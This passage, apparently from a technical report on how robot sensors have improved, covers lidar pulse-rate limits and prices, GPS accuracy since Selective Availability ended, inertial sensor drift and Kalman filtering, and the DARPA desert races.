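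Even this smooth curve came from a series of separate inventions. Until about 2004, engineers raised the rate by cutting the idle time after each measurement. The speed of light then set a limit. A pulse takes 6.7 millionths of a second to reach the ground from 1,000 metres and return, so an instrument that waits for each echo can take at most 150,000 readings a second from that height. In 2006, manufacturers found a way to send a second pulse before the first had come back. By 2009, rates had levelled off again at 200,000 to 266,000 readings a second. The next generation raised them by splitting the laser beam in two and measuring both halves.

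Accuracy, meanwhile, stopped improving. Roth attributes this mainly to satellite positioning, because an error in the aircraft's position shifts every point on the map.

### How the speed of light limits a lidar

Like sonar, a lidar has to wait for its echo, though for far less time. Light takes about 1.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel 200 metres and return. A sensor that waits for each echo before sending the next pulse can therefore take at most 750,000 readings a second at that range.

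The SICK scanner's 6,000 readings a second were far below this limit, but Velodyne's HDL-64E was already close to it. The HDL-64E had a range of 120 metres for bright objects such as cars. At that range, a sensor that detects one echo at a time can take at most 1.25 million readings a second, which is about what the HDL-64E produced. Further large gains therefore required sensors that detect echoes from several directions at once.

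The AT512 lidar produces 12.3 million readings a second. Light takes two microseconds to return from an object 300 metres away, so a sensor that measured one direction at a time could take only 500,000 readings a second at that range. The AT512 therefore has to measure about 25 directions at once.

Longer-range lidar also needs a smaller angle between neighbouring beams, because the beams spread apart as they travel. Verghese (2024), who directs sensor development at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compares two sensors in *Lidar and Autonomous Cars*. Both turn ten times a second, and each has points 17 centimetres apart at its maximum range.

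| | Short-range sensor | Long-range sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 20 m | 200 m |
| Angle between points | 0.5° | 0.05° |
| Time for an echo to return | 0.13 microseconds | 1.3 microseconds |
| Time available per direction | 139 microseconds | 14 microseconds |
| Pulses per direction | 900 | 9 |
| Detectors per direction | 10 | 1,000 |

The long-range sensor spends a tenth as long on each direction and must wait ten times as long for each echo, so it can send only a hundredth as many pulses in each direction. It makes up for this with a hundred times as many detectors, so both sensors have 9,000 chances to detect light from each direction.

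If the sensor has only one channel (a paired laser and receiver), the nine pulses also have to cover every row of the picture. With one pulse per point, that channel could cover nine rows. A 64-row sensor would need at least eight channels working in parallel, and more if it used several pulses per point.

### Weak echoes and eye safety

More channels can't make up for an echo that is too faint to detect. When an object is wider than the laser beam, the power that returns to the sensor is roughly proportional to

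$$\frac{\rho P A}{d^2}\exp(-2\alpha d)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the object reflects, $P$ is the laser's power, $A$ is the area of the receiving lens and $d$ is the distance. The exponential term covers light lost to fog, rain or snow, and $\alpha$ is larger in worse weather. In clear air this term is close to 1, so an object ten times as far away returns a hundredth of the light.

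Doubling the range in clear air therefore requires four times the laser power, four times the lens area or a detector that needs only a quarter of the light. A larger lens makes the sensor bulkier, and a more powerful beam can damage people's eyes.

The HDL-64E met the standard for a Class 1 laser, which is safe in normal use. As precautions, the lasers in Hall's patent lower their power when a strong reflection comes back, and they can't fire unless the unit is spinning, since a stationary beam could stay on the same eye.

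When total laser power is fixed, engineers have to choose between more points and longer range. Doubling the number of pulses halves the energy in each one, which cuts the range in clear air by about 29%. Better detectors are the main way to avoid this trade-off.

### Putting the channels on chips

Technicians had to line up each of the HDL-64E's 64 lasers with its detector. Velodyne's sales director, Wolfgang Juchmann, said in 2015 that lidar's components did not make it inherently expensive, but that building it took an "inordinate amount of manual labor", according to Mobility Engineering's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future*. Velodyne had sold only about a thousand lidars by then.

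Chip makers can produce rows of lasers and detectors already aligned, just as they produce many transistors at once. This lets lidar benefit from progress in the semiconductor industry.

The detectors have improved at a rate similar to Moore's law. They are single-photon avalanche diodes, which can respond to one particle of light. Verghese shows that their diameter fell from 50 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre in about ten years. That lets about 69 times as many fit in the same area, so the number doubled about every 1.6 years. But a hundred times as many detectors per direction support only ten times the range and detail, by the arithmetic in the table above.

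Other parts have less room to improve. The share of light particles that these diodes detect rose from 5% to 20%, and Verghese saw a way to reach about 40%. The share can't exceed 100%, so from 20% it could double only twice. The power of one type of laser diode rose from 60 to 140 watts between 2020 and 2024 without the beam becoming harder to focus, but eye safety limits how much of that power a designer can use.

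Designers can also try to save money by using fewer lasers and moving the beam faster. China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025), written for Hesai's stock-market listing in Hong Kong, describes the drawbacks. Each laser must fire more often, and the mirror must move faster, which wears the mirror out. Eventually the designer has to accept a narrower view or a coarser picture. Hesai had an interest in this conclusion because it sells sensors with many channels, but the argument follows from the time that light takes to return.

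### What a lidar costs

The early prices in the table are list prices for Velodyne's sensors, from Hizook and Mobility Engineering. Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment* (2018) reported the price cut for the 16-laser model. The trade publication Gasgoo gives the price of the ATX, a Hesai car sensor, for bulk buyers. The last row comes from Hesai's results for the third quarter of 2026, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Lidar revenue was RMB 977.8 million on 729,673 units, or about RMB 1,340 each.

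| Date | Sensor | Price | Price per laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Velodyne, 64 lasers | $75,000 | $1,170 |
| 2015 | Velodyne, 64 lasers | about $80,000 | $1,250 |
| 2015 | Velodyne, 32 lasers | about $40,000 | $1,250 |
| 2015 | Velodyne, 16 lasers | $8,000 | $500 |
| January 2018 | Velodyne, 16 lasers | $4,000 | $250 |
| 2025 | Hesai ATX, in volume | about $200 | not comparable |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Average of all Hesai lidars | about $200 | not comparable |

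The 64-laser unit didn't get cheaper between 2009 and 2015. Mobility Engineering described a tenfold fall in price since 2007, but that figure compares the 64-laser unit with one with a quarter as many lasers, so the price per laser fell by a factor of only 2.5.

The 2018 cut is better evidence because it halved the price of the same product. Velodyne attributed the cut to rising demand and a new factory with automated production. Gasgoo reports that Hesai's ATX cost half as much as its predecessor, after Hesai combined seven main components, including lasers, detectors and signal processors, in its chip design.

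### Why the halving time misleads

A fall from $80,000 in 2007 to $200 in 2026 is a factor of 400 in 19 years, which means the price halved about every 2.2 years, or fell about 27% a year. This rate looks much like Moore's law, but the calculation depends on several doubtful choices.

The starting date is also uncertain. The $80,000 price comes from 2015, when the HDL-64E was still on sale. Counting from 2015 shortens the halving time to 1.3 years for the same two prices.

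The two prices also measure different things. The first is what a laboratory would pay for one unit, while the second is an average over hundreds of thousands of units, most of which went to carmakers with large contracts. Some of the difference is therefore due to bulk discounts rather than better technology.

The sensors also do different jobs. One HDL-64E covered everything around a vehicle, while most of Hesai's customers buy sensors that cover only part of the view. Bamboo Works' *Hesai hits 2025 profit target one quarter ahead of schedule* reports that cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions should each need three to six lidars, worth about $500 to $1,000 in total. If such a set does the job of one HDL-64E, the price of covering a car's surroundings has fallen by a factor of 80 to 160, halving every 2.6 to 3 years since 2007. This is a rough estimate, because a modern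 set has a longer range than the HDL-64E.

An average of $200 also hides a large difference between customers. Hesai's finance chief, quoted in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026), said robot-related products brought in more than half of the company's total revenue of RMB 1,068 million. These products include robot lidars, robot joints and a system for making 3D models.

If we subtract all RMB 90.5 million that Hesai's newer businesses brought in, at least RMB 444 million remains for the 91,618 robot lidars, an average of more than RMB 4,800 (about $720) each. The 638,055 car lidars averaged less than RMB 840 (about $125). Almost nobody may have paid the overall average of about $200, and a robot builder who budgeted that much per sensor could have far too little money.

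### Estimating lidar's learning rate

Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units ever made, and Hesai has published enough figures for a rough test. The numbers below come from Hesai's 2024 release and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The cumulative total starts from the 103,000 units Hesai had shipped by the end of 2022.

| Year | Lidars shipped | Total shipped by year end | Product revenue per lidar | Share not for ordinary cars |
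|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80,462 | 103,000 | RMB 14,300 | 23% |
| 2023 | 222,116 | 325,000 | RMB 8,000 | 12% |
| 2024 | 501,889 | 827,000 | RMB 3,900 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,620,406 | 2,447,000 | RMB 1,800 | 15% |

Revenue per lidar fell by a factor of 7.8 between 2022 and 2025, while cumulative shipments rose by a factor of 23.8. The exponent in Wright's law is therefore

$$w = \frac{\ln 7.8}{\ln 23.8} \approx 0.65$$

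which gives a learning rate of $1 - 2^{-0.65}$, or about 36% per doubling of cumulative shipments. That is faster than the 23% for solar panels and slower than the 44% for transistors.

Wright's law is about cost, but revenue per lidar also depends on profit margins. Hesai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 39% in 2022 and 42% in 2025, so production costs per lidar must have fallen about as fast as revenue per lidar. A price war therefore can't explain the decline.

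The changing mix of products is a more serious problem. In 2023, ordinary cars accounted for 88% of Hesai's lidars but less than 40% of its revenue. The rest of the lidars went mainly to robotaxis and other robots, and each brought in roughly ten times as much as a car sensor. The share of car sensors rose to 91% in 2024, which would have lowered the average price even if every product had kept its price.

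We can partly correct for this by looking only at car sensors. The revenue shares imply that their average price was below about RMB 3,850 in 2023 and below RMB 840 in the third quarter of 2026. If the true prices were close to those limits, the average price of car sensors fell by a factor of 4.6, compared with 5.9 for all lidars. The learning rate over this period would be about 34% for car sensors, compared with 38% for all lidars.

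Even the lower figure probably partly reflects a change in the products being sold. Carmakers have begun to add short-range lidars for blind spots alongside the main sensor, so the typical car lidar may be less capable in 2026 than it was in 2023. The robot category was once mostly robotaxi sensors, but Hesai now has orders for more than ten million lidars for robotic lawnmowers.

The estimate also counts only Hesai's production, though the company could learn from its suppliers and competitors. And cumulative shipments nearly tripled every year, so the figures can't separate the effect of production from the effect of time.

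The price decline has recently slowed. Revenue per lidar roughly halved each year from 2022 to 2025. In the third quarter of 2025 it was about RMB 1,800, based on the shipments and revenue reported by Hesai (2025). A year later it had fallen 26%, to about RMB 1,340. Another halving would have brought it to about RMB 900.

### Forecasts of cheap lidar

A September 2019 article in School Transportation News used lidar as an example of exponential progress. It gave prices of $75,000 in 2012 and $40 in 2018, and forecast $10 for 2020. But in 2018 Velodyne had only just cut the price of its 16-laser sensor to $4,000, so the $40 device must have been much simpler, perhaps a rangefinder with a single fixed beam. Hesai's average price in 2026 was still 20 times the $10 forecast for 2020.

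In 2015, Mobility Engineering reported that the start-up Quanergy had raised $30 million from investors and promised a $100 lidar by 2018. Sensors suitable for self-driving cars were not that cheap by then. In November 2020, Velodyne attracted attention by announcing one for less than $500. An industry analyst quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Velodyne Preps for Volume Lidar* doubted that this was cheap enough for ordinary driver-assistance systems.

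Velodyne announced a $100 lidar, the Velabit, at the start of 2020. Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne releases Velabit LiDAR sensor at low price point* (2020) reported that it was already available at that price. Later that year, Velodyne's chief executive said the company had a "clear line of sight" to achieving a $100 price, which sounds more like a target. An announced price is weak evidence unless customers paid it.

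A single Velabit would not have replaced an HDL-64E. It had a range of 100 metres, but its field of view was only 60 degrees horizontally and 10 degrees vertically, about a sixteenth of the HDL-64E's. Covering the same view would have taken around 16 Velabits, costing $1,600.

Some of the early optimism about lidar prices proved justified, though prices took longer to fall than Quanergy had promised. In 2015, Juchmann said that carmakers wanted to pay $100 to $200 for a lidar, and expected prices to fall with mass production as they had for radar. Hesai's prices reached that range about ten years later, after its output had passed a million units a year.

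Manufacturers' own forecasts have also been wrong. In March 2024, Hesai expected to ship about 600,000 lidars that year and bring in $400 million to $450 million in revenue. It shipped 16% fewer lidars than that, and its revenue of about $285 million was 29% below the low end of the range. The company had overestimated both how many lidars it would sell and the average revenue from each.

Hesai forecast that it would ship 3 to 3.5 million lidars in 2026. It had shipped 1.83 million by the end of September, so to reach even the low end it would have to ship 1.17 million in the last quarter, 60% more than in the third. Its finance chief said car lidar sales were slower than expected because the car market was weak.

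## How have GPS and inertial sensors improved?

Civilian GPS became several times more accurate within about two minutes in May 2000, when the US government stopped intentionally degrading the signal. Since then, the satellites' own errors have halved roughly every 12 years. Inertial sensors became cheap about as fast as computer chips did. But the time a robot can navigate on them alone grows much more slowly than the sensors improve, because of how their errors build up.

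### The night GPS improved sevenfold

The designers of GPS expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military signal to about 10 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In tests, the civilian signal was much more accurate than expected, so the US military degraded it under a policy known as Selective Availability. The satellites added a slowly changing error to their clock signals, which shifted the distances receivers measured. Only military receivers could remove this error.

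The government ended its Selective Availability policy just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, an official comparison, gives results from a receiver in Erlanger, Kentucky. On 1 May, 95% of its positions fell within 45.0 metres of the centre, and on 3 May, within 6.3 metres. Receivers from Antarctica to Alaska recorded the change at the same moment.

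Sevenfold may be a slight overestimate. The FAA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Standard Positioning Service (SPS) Performance Analysis Report* (1999), from the US aviation regulator, gives an average 95% error of 28.5 metres at eight stations while Selective Availability was on. Against that baseline, the improvement at Erlanger was about 4.5-fold. The government's announcement, *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, predicted an improvement from 100 metres to 20, but 100 metres was the accuracy the government had promised, and users were already getting better accuracy than that.

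This improvement came from a policy decision and required no change to the satellites or receivers. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) told owners that their existing receivers would be more accurate without modification. The government could have made this decision years earlier, but by 2000 it had a commercial reason to. A White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), reported more than four million users and projected that the market would double to over $16 billion in three years. The military was also developing ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region, whereas Selective Availability affected the whole world.

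Nobody could have predicted the date from trends in clocks or receivers, but anyone following the politics had some warning, because President Clinton had announced in 1996 that the policy would end within ten years. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature, which made the change permanent, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

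### Slow progress in the satellites

GPS signals also contain unintentional errors, because the positions and clock times that satellites broadcast are predictions. An official chart, *Standard Positioning Service (SPS) Signal-in-Space Performance*, shows that the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 1.6 metres in 2001 to 0.9 metres in 2010, or about 6% a year. At that rate, the sevenfold gain of May 2000 would have taken about 30 years. More than half of the fall came in the first two years, and the later values fit a straight line about as well as an exponential.

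*The 2024 GPS accuracy improvement initiative* (Montenbruck and Steigenberger, 2025) extends the record. The error for ordinary civilian receivers was 0.7 to 0.9 metres between 2013 and 2015, levelled off at about 0.6 metres from 2019, and dropped to about 0.4 metres in early 2024. Over the full 23-year record, the error fell about fourfold, halving every 11.5 years on average, although the figures come from several different analyses.

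The drop in 2024 also required no new satellites. Operators switched two satellites to more stable clocks already on board, and sent fresh data more often to satellites with less stable clocks. A clock that drifts by one part in 10¹⁴ over a day is wrong by about 0.9 billionths of a second, or 26 centimetres of distance. Sending new data twice a day instead of once halves the time the clock has to drift between updates.

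Users gained much less than the satellites did. The signal error $s$ and the receiver's own error $r$ are independent, so the total error is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + r^2}$$

At a station in Brussels, the receiver's error was about 0.8 metres. For receivers that use two frequencies, the average satellite error fell from about 0.45 to 0.30 metres, which reduces the total error by 7% under the formula. Montenbruck and Steigenberger measured a fall of about 8% in horizontal position error, partly because the satellites were better arranged. Eliminating satellite error entirely would have cut the remaining error by only about another 6%.

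| Date | Where | Radius containing 95% of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2000 | Erlanger, Kentucky | 45.0 m |
| 3 May 2000 | Erlanger, Kentucky | 6.3 m |
| Around 30 January 2024 | Brussels | 1.76 m |
| Around 29 February 2024 | Brussels | 1.63 m |

If the two stations are comparable, the error fell 3.9-fold in the 24 years after the step, halving about every 12 years. Both stations had good antennas and receivers that corrected for the upper atmosphere. Accuracy also varies by location. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) reports an average horizontal error of about 1 metre across a worldwide network, but the 95% radius at the worst station each day was typically about 5 metres.

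### From metres to centimetres

A reference station is a GPS receiver whose exact location is known. It compares the distance it measures to each satellite with the true distance and broadcasts the difference, which nearby receivers subtract from their own measurements. This removes errors they share with the station, such as satellite clock errors and most of the atmospheric delay.

Differential GPS also removed most of the error from Selective Availability. The US Coast Guard's corrections gave an accuracy of 1 to 3 metres, and *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* predicted little change in this after Selective Availability was turned off in May 2000. Ships that already used these corrections therefore saw almost no sudden improvement.

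Satellites now broadcast GPS corrections to aircraft across much of North America. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) gives 95th-percentile horizontal errors ranging from 0.59 metres in Memphis to 1.31 metres in Arcata, California, for the last three months of 2025. The FAA attributes the Arcata result to the quality of the receiver there.

Centimetre accuracy requires a different measurement. An ordinary receiver times a code in the signal, and each element of the civilian code is about 293 metres long. Timing it to a hundredth of an element gives a distance to within 3 metres. The radio wave that carries the code has a wavelength of only 19 centimetres, so a hundredth of a wave is 2 millimetres. The distance to the satellite is

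$$d = (N + \phi)\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $N$ is the number of whole waves between satellite and receiver, and $\phi$ is the remaining fraction of a wave. The receiver can measure $\phi$ very precisely, but every wave looks the same, so it doesn't know $N$.

To find $N$, the receiver compares its measurements with those of a reference station, which cancels the shared errors. It then searches for whole numbers that give the same position from all the satellites. A mistake of one wave changes the calculated distance to a satellite by 19 centimetres, so wrong combinations soon give inconsistent positions. If a bridge blocks the signal, the receiver has to search again.

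*GPS Accuracy*, an official page from 2012, says that such systems can give positions to within a few centimetres in real time. Surveyors already had centimetre accuracy in the early 1980s, but they had to leave their receivers in place and process the data afterwards. Since then, the time and money needed for that accuracy have therefore fallen much more than the best accuracy has improved.

The Magellan NAV 1000, an early handheld receiver, cost about $3,000 in 1989. In 2010 the research firm iSuppli took apart an iPhone 4 and estimated that its GPS chip cost less than $2. Those figures imply that the price halved about every two years, but they compare the retail price of a complete device with the cost of one component bought by the million. Receivers accurate to a centimetre or so have also become cheap. Surveying sets cost tens of thousands of dollars in the 1990s. By 2019 a hobbyist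 could buy a receiver board with that accuracy for about $220, although it still needed an antenna and a source of corrections.

### Storms, walls and jammers

GPS signals slow down in the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere. The delay is proportional to $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the radio frequency, so a receiver that measures the distance at two frequencies can remove almost all of it:

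$$d = \frac{f_1^2 d_1 - f_2^2 d_2}{f_1^2 - f_2^2}$$

With the frequencies of the two older GPS signals, this works out as $2.55d_1 - 1.55d_2$. This combination reduces one kind of error, but the multiplication makes random errors in the measurements about three times as large.

Strong solar storms disturbed the ionosphere and affected GPS in early 2025, but every monitoring site still met the official standard, according to the FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (April 2025). That standard is fairly loose. The October 2025 edition gives it as a 95% horizontal error of 8 metres, averaged over the world.

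Storms can make GPS less useful even if the position stays accurate. India's correction system calculates a limit that the error should almost never exceed, so pilots know whether they can rely on the GPS position. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary* (2026) reports that this limit, usually 10 to 30 metres, rose to nearly 75 metres on a disturbed day in April 2026.

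Buildings cause errors that no reference station can correct. A signal that bounces off a wall travels farther than a direct one, and the extra distance depends on exactly where the receiver is. Indoors, the signal may be too weak to use. After travelling about 20,000 kilometres, it has a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts outdoors, and a roof weakens it further.

The same weakness makes GPS easy to jam. With a clear line of sight, a one-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away delivers about 15,000 times as much power to a simple antenna as a GPS satellite does. An attacker can also broadcast a false signal, which is known as spoofing.

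Airlines have lost GPS more often even as the satellites have become more accurate. The International Air Transport Association's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026) reports 28.1 signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The rate doubled in three years and then almost stopped rising, though late reports could still raise the 2025 figure.

Reports of interference grew faster. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026) says that reported jamming rose 67% and reported spoofing 193% between 2023 and 2025. But these reports cover only a small part of the recorded losses. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (2025) counts 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024. The gap may come partly from losses with other causes and partly from crews not filing reports.

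Interference also occurs far from war zones. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) describe interference one night in January 2026, when seven ships were approaching the port of Long Beach. RNTF, which campaigns for backups to GPS, reports in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) that interference affected Dutch aviation on 9 November. It thinks a Russian ship was the likely source.

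### From spinning wheels to silicon

Radio jamming doesn't affect inertial sensors, because they need no outside signal. They are hard to make accurate enough, however. Engineers have built gyroscopes in three main ways.

The oldest type of gyroscope uses a spinning wheel, whose axis keeps pointing in the same direction while the vehicle turns around it. Friction in the bearings slowly makes the axis drift. In 1953 Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT showed that a bomber could cross the United States on inertial guidance, with equipment that weighed more than a tonne. By the 1970s, airliners were crossing oceans with much smaller versions.

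Optical gyroscopes replace the wheel with light. Two beams travel around a loop in opposite directions, and if the loop is turning, one beam has slightly farther to go. In a coil of optical fibre, the beams end up out of step by

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{2\pi L D}{\lambda c}\,\Omega$$

where $L$ is the length of the fibre, $D$ is the diameter of the coil, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $c$ is the speed of light and $\Omega$ is the rate of rotation. Researchers demonstrated a gyroscope based on a ring-shaped laser in 1963 and one based on optical fibre in 1976. Without a spinning wheel there is much less to wear out, but the formula also explains why optical gyroscopes are hard to shrink. Halving both the length and the diameter leaves only a quarter of the signal.

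Micromachined gyroscopes are tiny vibrating structures that manufacturers etch from silicon, much as they make computer chips. When the sensor turns at a rate $\Omega$, a mass $m$ vibrating at speed $v$ experiences a sideways force of $2mv\Omega$, and the chip measures how far the mass moves in response. The force is minute because the mass is so small. Draper Laboratory demonstrated an early silicon gyroscope in 1991.

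Airbags created the first mass market for micromachined inertial sensors. A crash sensor has to detect a deceleration of tens of times the acceleration due to gravity, so it can tolerate a bias that would ruin navigation. The chip maker Analog Devices began mass-producing a silicon accelerometer for airbags in 1993, and US law soon required airbags in every new car. Gyroscopes followed in systems that stop cars from skidding.

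Phones then made the market much larger. The first iPhone, in 2007, used an accelerometer to detect which way up it was, and the iPhone 4 added a gyroscope in 2010. Robot builders benefited from sensors that other industries had paid to develop, as they had with Polaroid's sonar.

### Bias and price by grade

Engineers sort inertial sensors into grades. The table gives rough, typical values from around 2013 for a unit with three gyroscopes and three accelerometers. Real products vary several-fold within a grade.

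| Grade | Typical use | Gyroscope bias | Accelerometer bias | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Airliners | 0.01° per hour | 0.00005 *g* | About $100,000 |
| Tactical | Guided weapons, survey aircraft | 1° per hour | 0.001 *g* | About $10,000 |
| Consumer | Phones, toys | 100° per hour | 0.01 *g* | A few dollars |

A computer can measure and subtract the constant part of a sensor's bias, but the rest drifts with temperature and age or changes each time the sensor starts. The figures that matter for navigation therefore describe the bias that remains after this calibration.

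These figures do not follow one exponential. Gyroscopes in airliners already had a bias of around 0.01 degrees per hour in the 1970s, and those in the table are no better. Switching from spinning wheels to light mainly made gyroscopes more reliable, since airlines had little need for a smaller bias.

Silicon gyroscopes improved quickly from a poor start. In 2002 Analog Devices reported a bias drift of about 50 degrees per hour for a single-chip gyroscope. The company's specifications for later sensor units were about 6 degrees per hour in 2012 and 0.8 in 2017, which gives an average halving time of 2.5 years. But three products are too few to establish an exponential trend, especially since the first was a chip that cost about $30, while the later units contained several carefully calibrated sensors and cost over $1,000.

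Cheap gyroscopes provide a fairer test, at least for random noise, which manufacturers specify more consistently than bias. *Micromachined Inertial Sensors* (1998) reported that performance had improved tenfold every two years since 1991. That pace did not last. Specified noise fell tenfold between the $30 chip of 2002 and a popular InvenSense chip of about 2011. Over the next nine years, it fell by less than half in InvenSense's products.

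Gyroscope prices fell faster than gyroscope noise. iSuppli estimated that the iPhone 4's gyroscope, which measured rotation around three axes, cost $2.60. The $30 chip of 2002 measured only one axis, so the price per axis fell about 35-fold in eight years, halving every 1.6 years. Much of that drop may reflect the size of Apple's orders, as with bulk prices for lidar.

### Why better sensors gain so little time

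The computer adds up acceleration twice to find position, so a constant accelerometer bias $b$ causes a position error of $x = bt^2/2$ after a time $t$, according to Woodman. A bias of one thousandth of gravity is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. After 60 seconds, the error is 0.0098 × 3,600 / 2, or about 18 metres.

A gyroscope bias $\omega$ has to pass through one more addition. The computer's estimate of which way is down tilts by an angle $\omega t$, so it mistakes a small part of gravity, $g\omega t$, for sideways motion. Adding this up twice gives a speed error of $g\omega t^2/2$ and a position error of

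$$x = \frac{g\omega t^3}{6}$$

with $\omega$ in radians per second. A bias of one degree per hour causes an error of only 1.7 metres after a minute, but 1.7 kilometres after ten. (Over longer periods the Earth's curvature matters, and the error from a tilt swings back and forth about every 84 minutes instead of growing with the cube of time.)

Suppose a robot must know its position to within $E$ metres. Solving the two equations for time gives

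$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{b}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t = \left(\frac{6E}{g\omega}\right)^{1/3}$$

An accelerometer therefore needs a hundredth of the bias to last ten times as long, and a gyroscope needs a thousandth. The table applies the formulas to the three grades, treating each error separately.

| Grade | Accelerometer error after 1 minute | Gyroscope error after 1 minute | Accelerometer error reaches 10 m | Gyroscope error reaches 10 m |
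|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.9 m | 0.02 m | 202 seconds | 502 seconds |
| Tactical | 18 m | 1.7 m | 45 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Consumer | 177 m | 171 m | 14 seconds | 23 seconds |

Going from a consumer gyroscope to a navigation-grade one cuts the bias 10,000-fold but extends the time only about 22-fold.

Navigation time, the time until the error reaches the limit, would still grow exponentially if bias fell exponentially. If the bias is proportional to $\exp(-kT)$, where $T$ is the calendar year, navigation time is proportional to $\exp(kT/2)$ for an accelerometer and $\exp(kT/3)$ for a gyroscope. If the bias halved every two years, navigation time would double every four years for an accelerometer and every six years for a gyroscope.

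The accelerometer and gyroscope cause equal errors after $3b/(g\omega)$, which is about ten minutes for the tactical unit in the table. Before then the accelerometer causes most of the error, and afterwards the gyroscope does. If both sensors improve at the same rate, this crossover stays at ten minutes. As the time the unit can navigate accurately grows past the crossover, its doubling time lengthens from twice that of the sensors towards three times.

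### What the two sensors can do together

Inertial sensors keep working when GPS drops out, but they drift over time and GPS doesn't. They can also give hundreds of readings a second, while a GPS receiver may give only a few positions a second, with some scatter.

A program called a Kalman filter combines them. It uses the inertial sensors to predict the robot's position, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new GPS position. In the simplest case, the fraction is

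$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the GPS position. If the prediction is typically off by 3 metres and GPS by 4, then $K$ is 9/25, so the filter moves 36% of the way. The combined error is typically 2.4 metres, smaller than either.

The filter can also estimate the biases, which brings a larger gain. On a moving robot, a steady bias looks the same as a real acceleration in an inertial sensor's output. But if the position calculated from the sensor drifts 18 metres from the GPS position in a minute, following $bt^2/2$ for a bias $b$, the filter can infer a bias of about a thousandth of gravity and subtract it. With GPS positions good to 2 metres, a minute of data can determine the bias to within roughly a ninth of its value. This correction gives the robot the equivalent of a much better accelerometer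 without new hardware. The robot has to turn or change speed during the process, because otherwise a small tilt looks just like a bias.

When the robot then enters a tunnel, the inertial sensors start with a known position and speed and most of their bias removed. By the square-root rule, cutting the bias to a ninth triples the time the robot can travel before the accelerometer error reaches the same limit. But the biases drift away from their last estimates, so a cheap unit still can't replace GPS for an hour.

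The inertial sensors also help the robot recognise bad GPS data. If a reflected signal makes the robot appear to jump 30 metres to the left, but its accelerometers detected no such movement, the filter can reject the reading. The same check catches a crude spoofing attack. However, a careful attacker can shift the false position slowly enough to look like ordinary inertial drift, and the filter may then adjust good inertial data to match the false signal.

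## Do robots become more capable as fast as their parts improve?

Some robots have improved as fast as computer chips, but mostly while slow computers were their main limitation. Brooks compares two Stanford robots on a 2008 slide. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot guided by a camera, covered 20 metres in six hours. In 2005 the robot car Stanley covered 200 kilometres in the same time. The distance grew 10,000-fold in 26 years, doubling about every two years, the same rate as Moore's law.

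If the trend had continued until 2026, a robot car would cover about 340,000 kilometres in six hours. That is about 57,000 kilometres an hour, more than a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity. The distance covered in six hours stopped being a useful measure of progress once robots could drive about as fast as people, because there was little need for them to go much faster.

Stanley had almost reached that point in 2005, when it drove in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race with a speed limit on every stretch of the course. Driving at those limits would have taken about six hours, according to DARPA (2006), the US military research agency that ran the race. Stanley took just under seven, so even a perfect robot could have been only about 15% faster.

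The two machines also had different tasks. The Cart took 18 minutes to travel each metre, mostly because its computer was slow to work out from pictures where the obstacles were. Stanley had GPS and a list of 2,935 points along the route (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006), so it only had to stay on the road and avoid obstacles.

Results from the years in between show that progress was not steady. The table's 1995 entry is a drive across the United States by Navlab V, an experimental vehicle that Hans Moravec describes in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*.

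| Year | Distance in six hours on the trend | What robots did |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 20 m | The Cart covered 20 m |
| 1995 | 6 km | Navlab V drove at highway speed, steering itself more than 95% of the time |
| 2004 | 140 km | The best vehicle in DARPA's first race got stuck after 12 km |
| 2005 | 200 km | Stanley averaged about 185 km per six hours |
| 2026 | 340,000 km | Robot cars drive at ordinary traffic speeds |

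Navlab V was far above the trend for distance, but a person had to take over for the rest of the drive. The 2004 vehicles, which had nobody on board, were far below the trend.

### What changed between two desert races

DARPA held its first race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004 and its second in October 2005. Vehicles had to finish within ten hours without human help. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each vehicle failed in the first race. One flipped over at its first right-angle turn, one got tangled in wire, and a rock the size of a football stopped another.

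| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of course | 229 km | 212 km |
| Vehicles that started | 13 | 23 |
| Distance covered by the best vehicle | 12 km | 212 km |
| Distance covered by the median vehicle | 1.2 km | 42 km |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 |

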